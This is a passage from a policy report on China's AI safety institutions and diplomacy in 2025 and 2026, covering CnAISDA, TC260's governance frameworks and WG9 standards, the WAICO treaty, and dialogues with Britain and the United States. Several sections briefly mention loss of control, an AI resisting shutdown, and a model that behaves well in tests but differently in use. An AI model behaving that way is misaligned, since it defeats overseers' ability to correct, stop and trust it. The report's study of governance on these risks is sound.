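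The rivalry inside the government is harder to document. According to Sheehan, leading specialists pressed the government to create an institute, and the bureaucracy debated the idea through the late summer and fall. Unnamed sources told him that different parts of the bureaucracy were competing to control it. The bureaucracy eventually chose an association of existing organizations.

Lampton's bargaining theory would predict this outcome, because sharing is the easiest settlement among agencies of equal rank. Singer and colleagues similarly say that the network spared the government from having to "pick winners". But Canada, France and India, which do not have China's bureaucracy, also built networks from existing organizations, so a network alone does not prove there was a deadlock. The delay is somewhat better evidence of one, because China had a good reason to finish before November and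 did not.

### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA debuted on February 11, 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, chaired the event and introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. It would represent China in dialogue with other countries' institutes, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). More than 60 experts took part, including some from Berkeley, Oxford and MIT.

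The association has eight members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of AI
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao leads
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

CCID is the surprising member because it has little connection to AI. It is a research and service organization under MIIT that coordinates more than twenty other bodies, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support, or might speak for industrial development among members more concerned with safety. CCID and CAICT give MIIT two members, while the CAC has none.

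CnAISDA is based at Tsinghua University, where it has its address and telephone number and where many of its experts work. The website named ten experts at the launch but no director. The best known is Yao, who warned the World AI Conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue advises the State Council and chaired the committee under MOST that wrote the 2021 norms on keeping AI under human control. Zeng is also listed, although his Beijing institute is not a member. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now works at Tsinghua, does not appear on the website but has been the association's main public voice.

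At its launch, CnAISDA presented a founding document, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in English and Chinese. Like China's official texts, it keeps the UN as the central place for consultation, but it also gives the AI safety institutes an active role in discussing common risks and sharing good practices. It is much more direct about extreme danger than the texts China's diplomats wrote in 2024. It calls for scientific agreement on red lines, ways to stop dangerous models from spreading, and early warning of systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

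The English version calls for early warning "thresholds", while the Chinese version calls only for early warning. This difference is important because a threshold commits people to deciding in advance how dangerous is too dangerous, and thresholds were a central part of the ministerial statement that China had declined to join in Seoul. The association's name also puts "safety" first in English but "development" first in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the English order may be meant to stress safety for foreign audiences.

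### How close it is to the government

In Paris, the association said it had the government's support. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted soon afterwards that state media had covered the launch extensively but no government representative had publicly endorsed the new body. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the summit as Xi's special representative, with a delegation that Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes as low-key.

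An official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) later confirmed publicly that the government backs CnAISDA, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by the three researchers who wrote the 2025 study. Sheehan writes that the association is not formally part of the government, but that he and others "were told" it is under the NDRC. He takes this as another sign of the commission's growing role in coordinating AI policy.

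CnAISDA's backing is public, but the claim that it is under the NDRC rests on private accounts, and nobody has explained what being "under" the commission means in practice. The NDRC might approve the association's plans and appointments, or it might only be the office CnAISDA reports to. The difference matters considerably to a foreign government, because a message to CnAISDA would reach an agency that coordinates policy across the ministries in the first case, but might simply be filed in the second.

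### Compared with other institutes

Britain and the United States set up their institutes as new government bodies. The British institute started with a budget of £50 million a year and has had more than 100 full-time staff. Both institutes test companies' models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that cover testing. Both also do their own research, for example on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

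When Singer and colleagues published their study in June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory tested models, but CnAISDA itself did not. It also showed few signs of taking on other work inside China. Britain's institute is not a regulator either, but it has its own testers, so it can report its findings on a model without relying on another organization.

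CnAISDA's structure is closer to that of the Canadian and French institutes, which also divide their work among existing organizations, but its focus is closer to that of the first British and American ones. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control, whereas catastrophic risks are among the main concerns in CnAISDA's founding document.

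The institutes that China's counterpart wanted to meet were also changing. The American institute's founding director left after Trump took office, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it kept many of its functions. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organizations from trading with a listed body or transferring technology to it. The listing allows conversation, but it is unclear how much technical discussion is permitted, and AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage contact. Other countries had fewer obstacles. Singapore, for example, has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

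### A front for dialogue, or a use of existing expertise

There is a good case for seeing CnAISDA as a front. The Third Plenum had called for oversight of AI safety in China, but the association's main task is to talk to foreigners. Months after the launch, its website was still only in English. Elmgren and Guest's 2024 study had cited an English-only website as a reason to doubt that Zeng's earlier network was a real center of activity in China, and the same doubt applies to CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA largely to take part in global discussions. The association also let China join discussions about the most advanced models without imposing new duties on its own companies.

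The argument for building CnAISDA from existing organizations is that China already had groups that could test models and experts whom foreign scientists trusted. A new institute would have had to hire the same people away from them. Putting them under one name gave foreign institutes a single point of contact. It also raised the standing, in China and abroad, of experts who had warned about catastrophic risks for years. Singer and colleagues point out that the Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, and that the official account referred to "unprecedented risks" and to systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response. They think the experts around CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership, though the timing is the main evidence.

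The association's activities in July 2025 fit both descriptions. At the World AI Conference, it hosted panels on subjects such as how countries could verify one another's compliance with an agreement. It also reissued a set of company safety commitments that an industry alliance linked to CAICT had first published in December 2024 with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks (those of the most advanced models), but DeepSeek did not sign it.

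The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a CnAISDA member, did more substantial work separately. At the time of the conference, it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks and the results of tests on Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, so foreign institutes can more easily compare the results with their own. This work supports the argument that China has real expertise, but the laboratory did not need CnAISDA to produce it.

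The published record for 2026 is short. On July 18, again during the World AI Conference, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening workshop on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, India and other countries, and science officials from foreign embassies. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated testing and named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion". A researcher from the Shanghai laboratory described a model for rating the maturity of safety capabilities. Participants also discussed what role AI safety institutions should have.

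The presentations again came from the members. CnAISDA planned to continue research on testing, standards and international dialogue, and still described itself as a collaborative network. Sheehan, writing in 2026, could not tell whether it has any power beyond what its member institutions have. On this evidence, the association is a useful place to meet Chinese experts, but a foreign government that wants a model tested would still have to go to CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory.

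CnAISDA is also not the only Chinese body working on frontier AI risks. In March 2026 more than 50 experts met, in person and online, to plan a report on these risks for a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC hosts. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), Zeng chaired the meeting and his Beijing institute co-organizes the program. The CAC thus has its own forum on the subject, run by one of CnAISDA's experts through an institute that CnAISDA left out. CAICT has also added frontier risks to its own safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

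### What Framework 2.0 says about loss of control

CnAISDA has no member from TC260, the committee under the CAC that writes China's technical standards for AI safety. TC260 worked with CNCERT, a cybersecurity emergency center also under the CAC, on version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it published on September 15, 2025, a year after the first. In their analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Sheehan and Singer found many other contributors in the framework's acknowledgments, including laboratories, universities, Alibaba, Huawei and the country's most influential technical organizations.

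The new framework kept the structure of the old one but classified risks in more detail and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The new framework matches specific risks with technical countermeasures and adds broader policies, including a proposed system for assessing AI safety.

Sheehan describes the framework as having a "significant focus" on extreme risks such as loss of human control. The first version had already raised the possibility that AI might become uncontrollable, and version 2.0 gave the subject more weight. China Briefing's *China’s Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* slightly overstates the change when it credits version 2.0 with adding loss of control to the committee's list of risks. The framework uses "loss of control" for dangerous knowledge getting out of hand as well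 as for AI that escapes human direction.

Version 2.0 also went further than its predecessor on open-source models and employment. It recognized that people could misuse open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. This was notable because China has many of the leading open-source developers. A few months earlier, Fu Ying had defended such models in the *South China Morning Post*, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find. The framework also warned of a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor". But its measures are often thin. For the misuse of open-source models, it recommends only better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others, which the Carnegie Endowment analysis calls unsatisfying.

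The framework is guidance, and Chinese institutions have tended to leave warnings about extreme risks out of more authoritative documents. Elmgren and Guest noticed that when TC260 began turning its February 2024 technical document into a national standard, the first draft omitted the original's reference to "long-term risks". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that China's first national standards on AI security, finalized in 2025, dealt with current harms and not frontier risks. The guidelines for responding to AI emergencies that TC260 issued a week after version 2.0 did not explicitly address frontier risks either (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #23*).

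One explanation is that a company can only comply with a standard if somebody can measure whether it has, and the science of testing for dangerous abilities is immature everywhere. Another is that the government has not decided how much the danger matters. In ChinaTalk's May 2026 discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker said that Chinese officials had raised AI safety as something to think through but had not made up their minds. Some Chinese experts are more alarmed. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a World Internet Conference report that Zeng co-led pointed to loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of people.

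Official attention has grown since then. In July 2026 Xi made his first known mention of the risk of losing control of AI in a public speech, although DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* doubts that he meant exactly what safety researchers mean by it. In September Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks, and that TC260 had released version 3.0 of the framework. After version 2.0, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that these yearly updates let the CAC keep its influence over AI policy without rushing out new binding rules.

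### Working Group 9

In January 2025 TC260 had published a draft plan of 24 existing and future standards, including new ones on loss of control, testing and the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). A new Working Group 9 (WG9) for AI security (*anquan* again, which could equally be translated as "safety") is now responsible for such work. The committee invited applications on March 20, 2026, and formally established the group during a week of meetings in Zhuhai that began on March 31. Sheehan reports that the risks listed in Framework 2.0 guide the development of new standards, and expects WG9 to become important in how the Chinese state handles frontier risks.

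Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. He is also one of CnAISDA's listed experts and has spoken publicly about losing control of AI. His two roles give the association a personal link to the CAC's standards work, though it has no formal one. WG9 began with 89 member organizations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026) states that any organization with legal status in China and relevant business can apply. Foreign companies can therefore join through a subsidiary, an option that foreign safety institutes don't have.

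At its first meeting, the group discussed eight proposals for new standards and five standards already in development. One of the proposals covers the use of large models by government bodies, according to the agenda SESEC (2026) published. The second meeting, in Shanghai on May 12 and 13, had 16 proposed national standards to consider, and more than 350 people attended (Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026)). TC260 also published a 90-page report on AI agents in 2026. The report maps risks to each of an agent's abilities, such as perception and planning (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). Some of the measures it recommends suggest concern about loss of human control.

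Two of WG9's projects would be mandatory standards. One covers AI companions and other services that imitate people, and accompanies a regulation that the CAC issued in April 2026. The group's leaders expect to publish that standard in April 2027.

The second, which the CAC proposed and the state-owned telephone company China Mobile is drafting, sets basic requirements for AI agents on phones, on computers and in the cloud. Developers would have to keep logs, let a person intervene in high-risk operations, and provide an emergency shutdown. These are ordinary product rules, not tests of whether the underlying model would try to evade its operators. Still, they would give legal force to a small part of the principle that people must be able to stop an AI system, which the earlier national standards had not done. SESEC reports debate over making the standard mandatory, because the technology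 is immature, the definition of an "intelligent agent" is unclear, and some stakeholders worry that binding rules this early could hold back innovation.

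## China's dialogues with other governments and its own proposals, 2025 and 2026

CnAISDA's experts could discuss loss of control with foreign scientists, but only officials could state China's position. Outside the talks with the United States, two vice premiers, an arms control diplomat, a vice-minister of science and the minister of industry each did so at different times in 2025 and 2026. China also began to build its own international AI organization.

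### Two vice premiers abroad

Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 21, 2025. He sits on the Politburo Standing Committee and chairs the Party commission that the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) serves. In his speech, he called unrestrained competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a very likely but neglected danger, and promised that China would not take part in a reckless race. He also said that AI must not become a "game for the rich" and that the UN should be as central to governing AI as it had been to governing nuclear and biological risks.

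According to Concordia AI, Ding's speech was the first time anyone at his level had called international competition in AI a gray rhino. Chinese leaders rarely use the term for a specific risk, and when they used it in finance, government action tended to accompany it. The speech is therefore some evidence of real concern among top leaders. But Ding was warning about a race between countries, which is a different problem from operators losing control of a model. Warning against a race also serves the Chinese government's interests, since it objects to export controls.

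Three weeks later Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing went to the AI Action Summit in Paris as Xi's special representative. He far outranked the vice-minister who had gone to Bletchley. China joined more than 60 signatories of the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not sign. In Seoul nine months earlier, the United States and Britain had signed and China had not. The Paris statement was easier for China to sign because it required less on safety than earlier summits had. It mainly promoted AI development, treated safety and trust as conditions for that development, and contained no concrete safety protocols.

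Geopolitechs, whose author attended side events in Paris, described how Chinese participants saw the change. Some expected the safety debate to cool until scientists had stronger evidence that extreme dangers were close. Some were shocked when the American vice president, J.D. Vance, attacked European-style regulation, because they had assumed that the United States and the European Union agreed on AI safety. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation regarded the network of AI safety institutes as an attempt to settle testing methods within the West and exclude China. Some Chinese experts feared that their country would feel compelled to set up a rival system of standards, which they thought would be bad for everyone.

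### The dialogue with Britain

China and Britain held a government dialogue on AI in Beijing on May 20, 2025. According to *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the chairs were Sun Xiaobo, director-general of the ministry's Department of Arms Control, and Chris Jones, head of the international science and technology department at the British foreign office. Sun brought officials from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), MOST, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Staff from Britain's science and trade departments, the Cabinet Office and the British embassy in Beijing also attended.

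The same four domestic agencies had met the Americans in Geneva a year earlier. Though two meetings are limited evidence, they suggest that China has a fairly settled group of agencies for official talks on AI and changes the chair to suit the occasion. The chair in Geneva came from the department that manages relations with the United States, while the chair in Beijing came from a department organized by subject rather than by country, as his British counterpart did. If the choice of lead office signals how a government sees a dialogue, as Asia Society argues, China treated the British talks as more about AI and less about a difficult relationship than the American talks.

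There were also smaller differences from Geneva. The Chinese account does not list the Party's foreign affairs office, which had sent people to Geneva, and it now names the NDRC before MOST. The order of NDRC, MOST and MIIT matches the signatures on the 2023 rules for generative AI, so it probably reflects ordinary protocol.

China and Britain exchanged views on the opportunities and challenges of AI and on their own policies, and supported further exchanges and "practical cooperation". They agreed to stay in touch on global AI governance, to help developing countries build their capacity, and to advance the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation adopted in 2024. The Chinese account contains no complaint about export controls. Britain could not lift the American restrictions on chips, so China had less to gain by protesting.

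The calmer tone did not produce more detail. The account names no specific danger, does not mention testing models, and sets no date for another round. It also omits CnAISDA and Britain's AI Security Institute, although the institute belongs to the science department that attended. The right agencies were there and there was little open conflict, but the meeting still ended, at least in public, with the themes of China's UN resolution. The dispute over chips therefore cannot be the only reason China's official talks on AI stay general.

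### The foreign ministry's coordinator for AI

Sun's department now handles AI for the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA), although AI is not among its official functions. The MFA describes the department's work as arms control, disarmament, nonproliferation, export control, and global and regional security. The department organizes treaty negotiations, works with other departments on compliance, and guides Chinese missions abroad. In late 2025, it listed consultations with France on arms control and nonproliferation among its activities.

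The arms control department's web page on AI, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, shows how far the department's role has spread. It includes a 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, which falls within arms control. But it also includes a 2022 position paper on AI ethics, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, the Shanghai Declaration, and plans for helping developing countries, most of which have little to do with weapons. The arrangement has some advantages, because arms control diplomats know how to negotiate technical texts and already deal with export controls, China's main grievance.

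By July 2026 Sun had a second title, Coordinator for AI Affairs. He used it in Shanghai on July 7, when he answered reporters' questions about that year's World AI Conference (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026)). He used it again in August at a Xi'an meeting on AI and human development that the UN's deputy secretary-general also attended. In October he addressed the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee under his other title, director-general for arms control. The second title lets him talk about AI and development without appearing as an arms control official.

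The title is useful to foreign governments because it identifies one person in the MFA to call about AI. But Sun coordinates AI affairs for the MFA, and nothing in the title gives him authority over a domestic ministry. Even within the MFA, he shares responsibility for AI with Wang Lei, the coordinator for cyber and digital affairs. A proposal about AI models that can carry out cyberattacks would concern both of them before it reached the CAC or the security ministries.

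### The 2025 Action Plan

China made its largest proposals in Shanghai. On July 26, 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization at the opening of the World AI Conference. More than 1,000 senior representatives from over 40 countries and international organizations attended, according to the Shanghai government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu addressed the high-level meeting the same day.

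China also issued its Global AI Governance Action Plan that day. The plan is a Chinese policy document, so it does not bind other governments. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Sun said in July 2026 that China had made progress in carrying out the plan and was helping Global South countries build AI capacity.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi promoted the proposed organization to Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea in November 2025, and by June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations. On July 16, 2026, a year after China proposed the organization, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai, where the organization, known as WAICO, is to have its headquarters. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, WAICO's purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance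 and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". China had used the same three adjectives in its account of the Geneva talks.

The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that the first signatories included China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela and many African and Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed at the end of July. By August 12, Foreign Minister Wang Yi counted 38 founding members. No member of the G7 or the European Union had joined. Singapore was considering an invitation, and Bangladesh had chosen to be an observer.

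Sytnik (2026), in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an opinion piece in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, describes the terms of the agreement:

- Each member has one vote in the council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority.
- The organization deals only with civilian AI.
- Its only permanent bodies are the council and a secretariat.
- Members settle disputes through consultation, without compulsory arbitration.
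- With the council's approval, it can accept money from governments, companies and individuals on top of members' annual dues.

Some members could have more influence than others despite having equal votes. Sytnik points out that China hosts the headquarters and is the agreement's depositary, which means it keeps the official text and receives ratifications. The agreement sets no limit on how much one donor may give and requires no public register of donations. A country that paid for most of the organization's projects could therefore shape its agenda without winning any votes.

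For AI risk, WAICO's lack of a permanent, independent body of scientific experts matters more. WAICO intends to help align rules and technical standards, which requires experts who can judge whether a proposed test measures anything useful. It could borrow experts from its members, including China, which has many, but members with few specialists of their own would then have to rely largely on Chinese judgment. Because the agreement excludes military AI, WAICO also could not extend the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

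Supporters see WAICO mainly as a remedy for exclusion. Xi called it an answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the ceremony, described it as a "natural development" of Xi's initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. Sytnik makes a more practical case for it. The UN can help 193 countries agree on principles, but it does not hand out chips, cloud computing or rights to use models. WAICO could train specialists, run joint projects, and match countries that need technology with those that can supply it.

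The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* argues that WAICO needs no formal authority to influence how the world uses AI, and that Western governments would be wrong to dismiss it as theater. This is plausible, because a country that gets its models, training and standards through WAICO would probably find it easier to keep using Chinese technology. WAICO could therefore achieve its own aims without doing much about dangerous models.

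Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, in June 2026 and became a founder of WAICO a month later. Sytnik reports that Washington then drafted a warning that countries belonging to both could lose their place in Pax Silica. The warning was only a draft, but it may help explain why Singapore, another Pax Silica member, has been slow to decide whether to join WAICO. The rival systems that Chinese experts had worried about in Paris were beginning to form, and the American and Chinese governments had both contributed to them.

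The MFA leads on WAICO. Wang Yi signed the agreement, his officials received later signatories, and his spokesman announced its progress. The NDRC also appears to be involved. In June 2026 Wang presented a white paper on global governance at a press conference, but when a reporter asked about AI, Zhou Haibing, the NDRC's deputy head, answered, according to China Daily. The NDRC issued its own plan for international AI cooperation a month later. Most likely, diplomats recruit the members and the NDRC helps decide what China will offer them.

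WAICO was still being set up at the end of 2026. China's legislature approved ratification on November 6 (Beijing Daily, 2026). Three days later, the MFA's spokesman said that China was the first to ratify and would keep working to get the organization running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South (Yicai, 2026). Russia's government has also accepted the agreement. Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian business site, says the agreement takes effect on November 26, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree and may have confused the two.

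### Who spoke at the meetings of 2026

The table lists the main meetings outside the American channel. It does not cover every bilateral contact.

| Date | Meeting | Who represented China | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | World Economic Forum, Davos | Ding Xuexiang | Politburo Standing Committee |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Zhang Guoqing | Politburo |
| May 2025 | Dialogue with Britain, Beijing | Sun Xiaobo | MFA |
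| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India | Chen Jiachang | MOST |
| May 2026 | UN group on AI capacity-building, New York | Fu Cong and Chen Jiachang | MFA and MOST |
| June 2026 | UN exchanges on military AI | Shen Jian | MFA |
| July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | Li Lecheng | MIIT |
| July 2026 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Xi Jinping | Party and state leader |

The CAC did not lead the Chinese delegation at any of these meetings, although it was the lead author of Xi's initiative. It took part in the British dialogue and has its own international forum, the World Internet Conference. But a foreign official who met only the heads of these delegations would not have met anyone from the CAC, the agency that can order a Chinese company to test a model.

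China sent Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, to the AI Impact Summit in India in February, returning to the rank and ministry that had represented it at Bletchley. Chen presented Xi's initiative and China's progress in AI, and mentioned risks that countries must face together, according to I-AIIG (2026), the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan heads. Officials from the MFA and the embassy also attended. One of the institute's researchers joined the delegation as an expert and went to a side event on the science of frontier AI safety, so an academic again handled the more technical discussion.

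The modest delegation is weak evidence that China had lost interest. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reported that a participant called Chinese attendance "almost nonexistent" but pointed to a clash with the Chinese New Year. China still endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did the United States and more than 80 other countries and organizations. The declaration's passage on security, reproduced in Mint's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by 88 nations* (2026), recognizes the value of "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. China and the United States agree on little else about AI, but both could accept this text, partly because it commits them to so little.

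The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on July 6, under a mandate from the General Assembly. MIIT's minister, Li Lecheng, headed the Chinese delegation. During the same two days, the MFA's AI coordinator met the press in Shanghai. According to East Money's *李乐成出席联合国首届人工智能治理全球对话* (2026), Li said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, offered help to countries in the Global South, and called for a framework and standards with broad support. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in a session on "bridging AI divides". Choosing MIIT to lead the delegation was new for a meeting of this kind, though it fits the ministry's growing role at home. At the Shanghai conference later that month, MIIT guided the release of an action plan on AI ethics.

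Xi attended that conference in person for the first time (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). In the two previous years, Li Qiang had given the opening speech. Xi's presence gave WAICO the strongest backing available in the Chinese system and made it harder for any ministry to delay, but it did not settle which ministry should handle AI risk.

China made its most specific official proposal on testing that month in a different forum, a UN meeting on cybersecurity in New York from July 20 to 24. Its delegation submitted a position paper calling for a global standard and system for rating the cybersecurity risk of large AI models. Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026) reports that the paper also opposes technological monopolies and insists that countries be free to choose their own AI products. Those complaints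 are familiar, but engineers could work on the request for a rating system. China had a direct interest in the subject, since in March the MFA had publicly responded to reports that the United States was using AI to strengthen cyberattacks against China.

The proposal also shows the gap between the agencies that speak for China and those that test AI models. The MFA submitted the paper, but Chinese knowledge of what AI models can do in cyberattacks is held by CAICT, by the bodies under the CAC, and reportedly by the Ministry of State Security. To negotiate such a system, diplomats would need those bodies to help design the tests, and some of the bodies would have to reveal methods they prefer to keep secret. Other governments' security agencies would face the same problem.

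China was not among the six countries that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026, The Next Web reported. France and Canada signed, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. China's absence is weak evidence of its position, since almost no other governments signed, and the United States didn't either.

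### Tsinghua's talks with American experts

The most detailed discussion of loss of control took place in an unofficial (Track 2) dialogue on AI and international security, which Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run since October 2019. The series began four years before the governments agreed to hold official talks and continued through the long gap after Geneva. CISS says it had reached 14 rounds by mid-2026.

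The thirteenth round brought more than 30 people to Dubai on November 15 and 16, 2025. Da Wei, the director of CISS, and Colin Kahl, a former senior official at the US Department of Defense, spoke. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports that the group worked on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers. Participants discussed how to manage the risk in specific scenarios. This forces people to be concrete, because two experts who agree that AI must stay under human control can still disagree about whether a given incident requires a warning, a shutdown or a call between governments.

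They also compared what each side means by "loss of control". TC260's 2025 framework gives the term two meanings, so an American could take a Chinese promise to prevent loss of control to be about AI that resists shutdown when the speaker had bomb-making instructions in mind. CISS reports that the discussion improved mutual understanding but does not give a shared definition.

The group then ran two exercises. One was on threats to national security from non-state actors, such as terrorists or criminals who gain access to powerful AI. The other was on "inconsistencies in AI system behavior", which CISS does not explain but which could include a model that behaves well in tests but differently in use. Participants also discussed AI and nuclear weapons, starting from what Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima. Neither government had published any follow-up to that agreement, so the experts were discussing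 questions officials had left open, including where human control over a nuclear decision begins.

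## The renewed talks between China and the United States in 2026

Ten months after the experts met in Dubai, the Chinese and American governments held their first announced dialogue on AI since Geneva, during a round of trade talks. A Chinese vice premier and the American treasury secretary led it, whereas diplomats had led the Geneva meeting. Xi and Trump also discussed AI at their 2026 summits in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

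### The agreement in Beijing

Trump visited China from May 13 to 15. Four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo said that the two leading AI powers needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance. He gave no date and did not say which agency would lead.

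Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower plan, in which the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from nonstate actors such as terrorists and criminals, according to CFR, an American think tank. As at Woodside in 2023, the Americans named a specific danger, while the Chinese named only a general field. Bessent's topic was easier to discuss than the runaway AI that American officials raised in Geneva. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative already listed terrorists and organized crime among its concerns, so China could talk about them without taking a new position.

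A serious protocol might still have been hard for China to accept. Many leading Chinese developers release open-source models, and a government that wanted to keep those models from criminals would have to consider limiting what companies release. Neither side mentioned this in public.

Specialists disagreed about the value of the agreement. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Fudan University was more hopeful, crediting the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue and calling the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

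### How AI entered the economic channel

The American choice of Bessent seems to have largely determined who would speak for China. Governments usually choose an official who matches a visitor's rank and field, and Bessent already had a regular Chinese counterpart on economic matters, Vice Premier He Lifeng. In his guide to possible Chinese partners written after the Beijing summit, Sheehan called He Lifeng the most logical person for Bessent to deal with on AI too.

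The Ministry of Finance was reportedly involved even earlier, when Vice-Minister Liao Min helped Bessent set up the dialogue before the summit. The ministry has little direct part in AI policy and was probably involved mainly because it is the Treasury's natural counterpart. Sheehan thought it might keep a coordinating role, but Chinese accounts of the later talks do not mention the ministry.

He Lifeng is a member of the Politburo, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls him China's "lead person" for economic and trade affairs with the United States. He also runs the office of the Party's Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs. He ranks much higher than Yang Tao, the foreign ministry department head who led the delegation in Geneva.

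According to Sheehan, He also served as vice-chair and then chair of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) between 2014 and 2022, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie now runs it. Since the NDRC reportedly coordinates AI policy among the ministries, He can probably get its help easily. But his link to the agency is personal. The vice premier formally responsible for it and for the Ministry of Finance is Ding Xuexiang, who outranks him. Sheehan says he does not know what overall effect these overlapping ties have, but he is inclined to think them useful in a negotiating partner.

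He Lifeng has less influence over the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which serves a different Party commission. That commission's chair, Cai Qi, outranks him because Cai sits on the Politburo Standing Committee. If the talks produced a promise about testing models, He Lifeng would need Cai's or Xi's agreement before the CAC had to act on it.

The choice of an economic official is weak evidence that China regards AI risk as a trade issue. Asia Society's method of inferring a government's view from its choice of lead office would support that reading, but the choice seems to have started in Washington. The economic channel was also practical because the trade teams were already meeting regularly, so the governments could add AI to their agenda without first agreeing on a new forum.

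The channel also brought in the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which handles China's export controls and had been absent from the 2024 meeting in Geneva. American participants complained that export controls had dominated that meeting. MOFCOM's presence could help, because a trade negotiation has a separate place for that dispute. It could also hurt, because trade negotiators routinely exchange concessions and may be tempted to treat a safety measure as another concession to trade.
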